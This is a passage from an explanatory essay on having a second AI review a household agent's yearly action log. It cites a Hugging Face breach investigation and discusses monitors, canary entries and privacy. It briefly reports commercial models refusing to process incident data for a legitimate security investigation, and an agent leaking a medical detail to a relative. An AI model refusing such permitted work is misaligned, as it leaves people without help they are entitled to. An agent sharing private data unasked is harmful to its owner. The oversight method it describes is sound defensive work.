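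Reading the log itself is a better job for AI. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, nearly as many as the example household's agent produces in a year. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents took hours instead of the usual days to read the full log, reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys.

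The full story took longer to come out. Hugging Face published the disclosure on July 16, and Willison (2026) noted the release of its detailed technical timeline on July 28. The company also had security specialists directing the work who knew an attack had taken place, whereas an owner opening a year's log doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

A second investigation shows how quickly the effort grows. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the same incident from OpenAI's side. In six days at the company, the three investigators received more than 1,000 transcripts and had to make sense of over 70,000 messages and files, about four years of the example household's log. The agents had sent one another most of these within five days. The investigators used AI to sort the messages by purpose,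 but merged two categories because it couldn't reliably tell them apart. They also had to reconstruct the message times.

A household has easier questions. Unlike a monitor that judges each action as it happens, an AI reader at the end of the year can also compare actions months apart. It can match every payment with a request, notice that the grocery bill has gradually risen by a third, or group 52 identical weekly orders so that the owner needs to look at only one. Above all, it can answer specific questions. If asked to "list every message that mentions my health, and who received it", it would find the medical detail sent to the owner's brother, which the filter for money, deletions and new recipients missed.

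The AI reader needs the raw log and the owner's original requests, not the agent's summary. Like a monitor, it should preferably run on a different model from the agent. It will also raise false alarms, but in a yearly review the only harm is the time the owner spends dismissing them.

Sampling the records the reader didn't flag is a weak check on its work. If it leaves 17,350 records unflagged and one of them is harmful, a random sample of 200 has about a 1% chance of including it. Canaries work better with software than with a person, who would get bored, so the owner's partner could have another program write 100 invented harmful entries instead of ten. If the reader flags 90 of them, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%, which is precise enough to act on.

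The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An owner who uploads a year of mail and payments to a second company gives it everything the first one already has. Hugging Face avoided this partly by accident. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran a downloadable model on its own computers, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. Most households couldn't run a model that large, but they could filter the exported log by amount and recipient in a spreadsheet, remove names and account numbers, and give an outside model only the few hundred records that remain.
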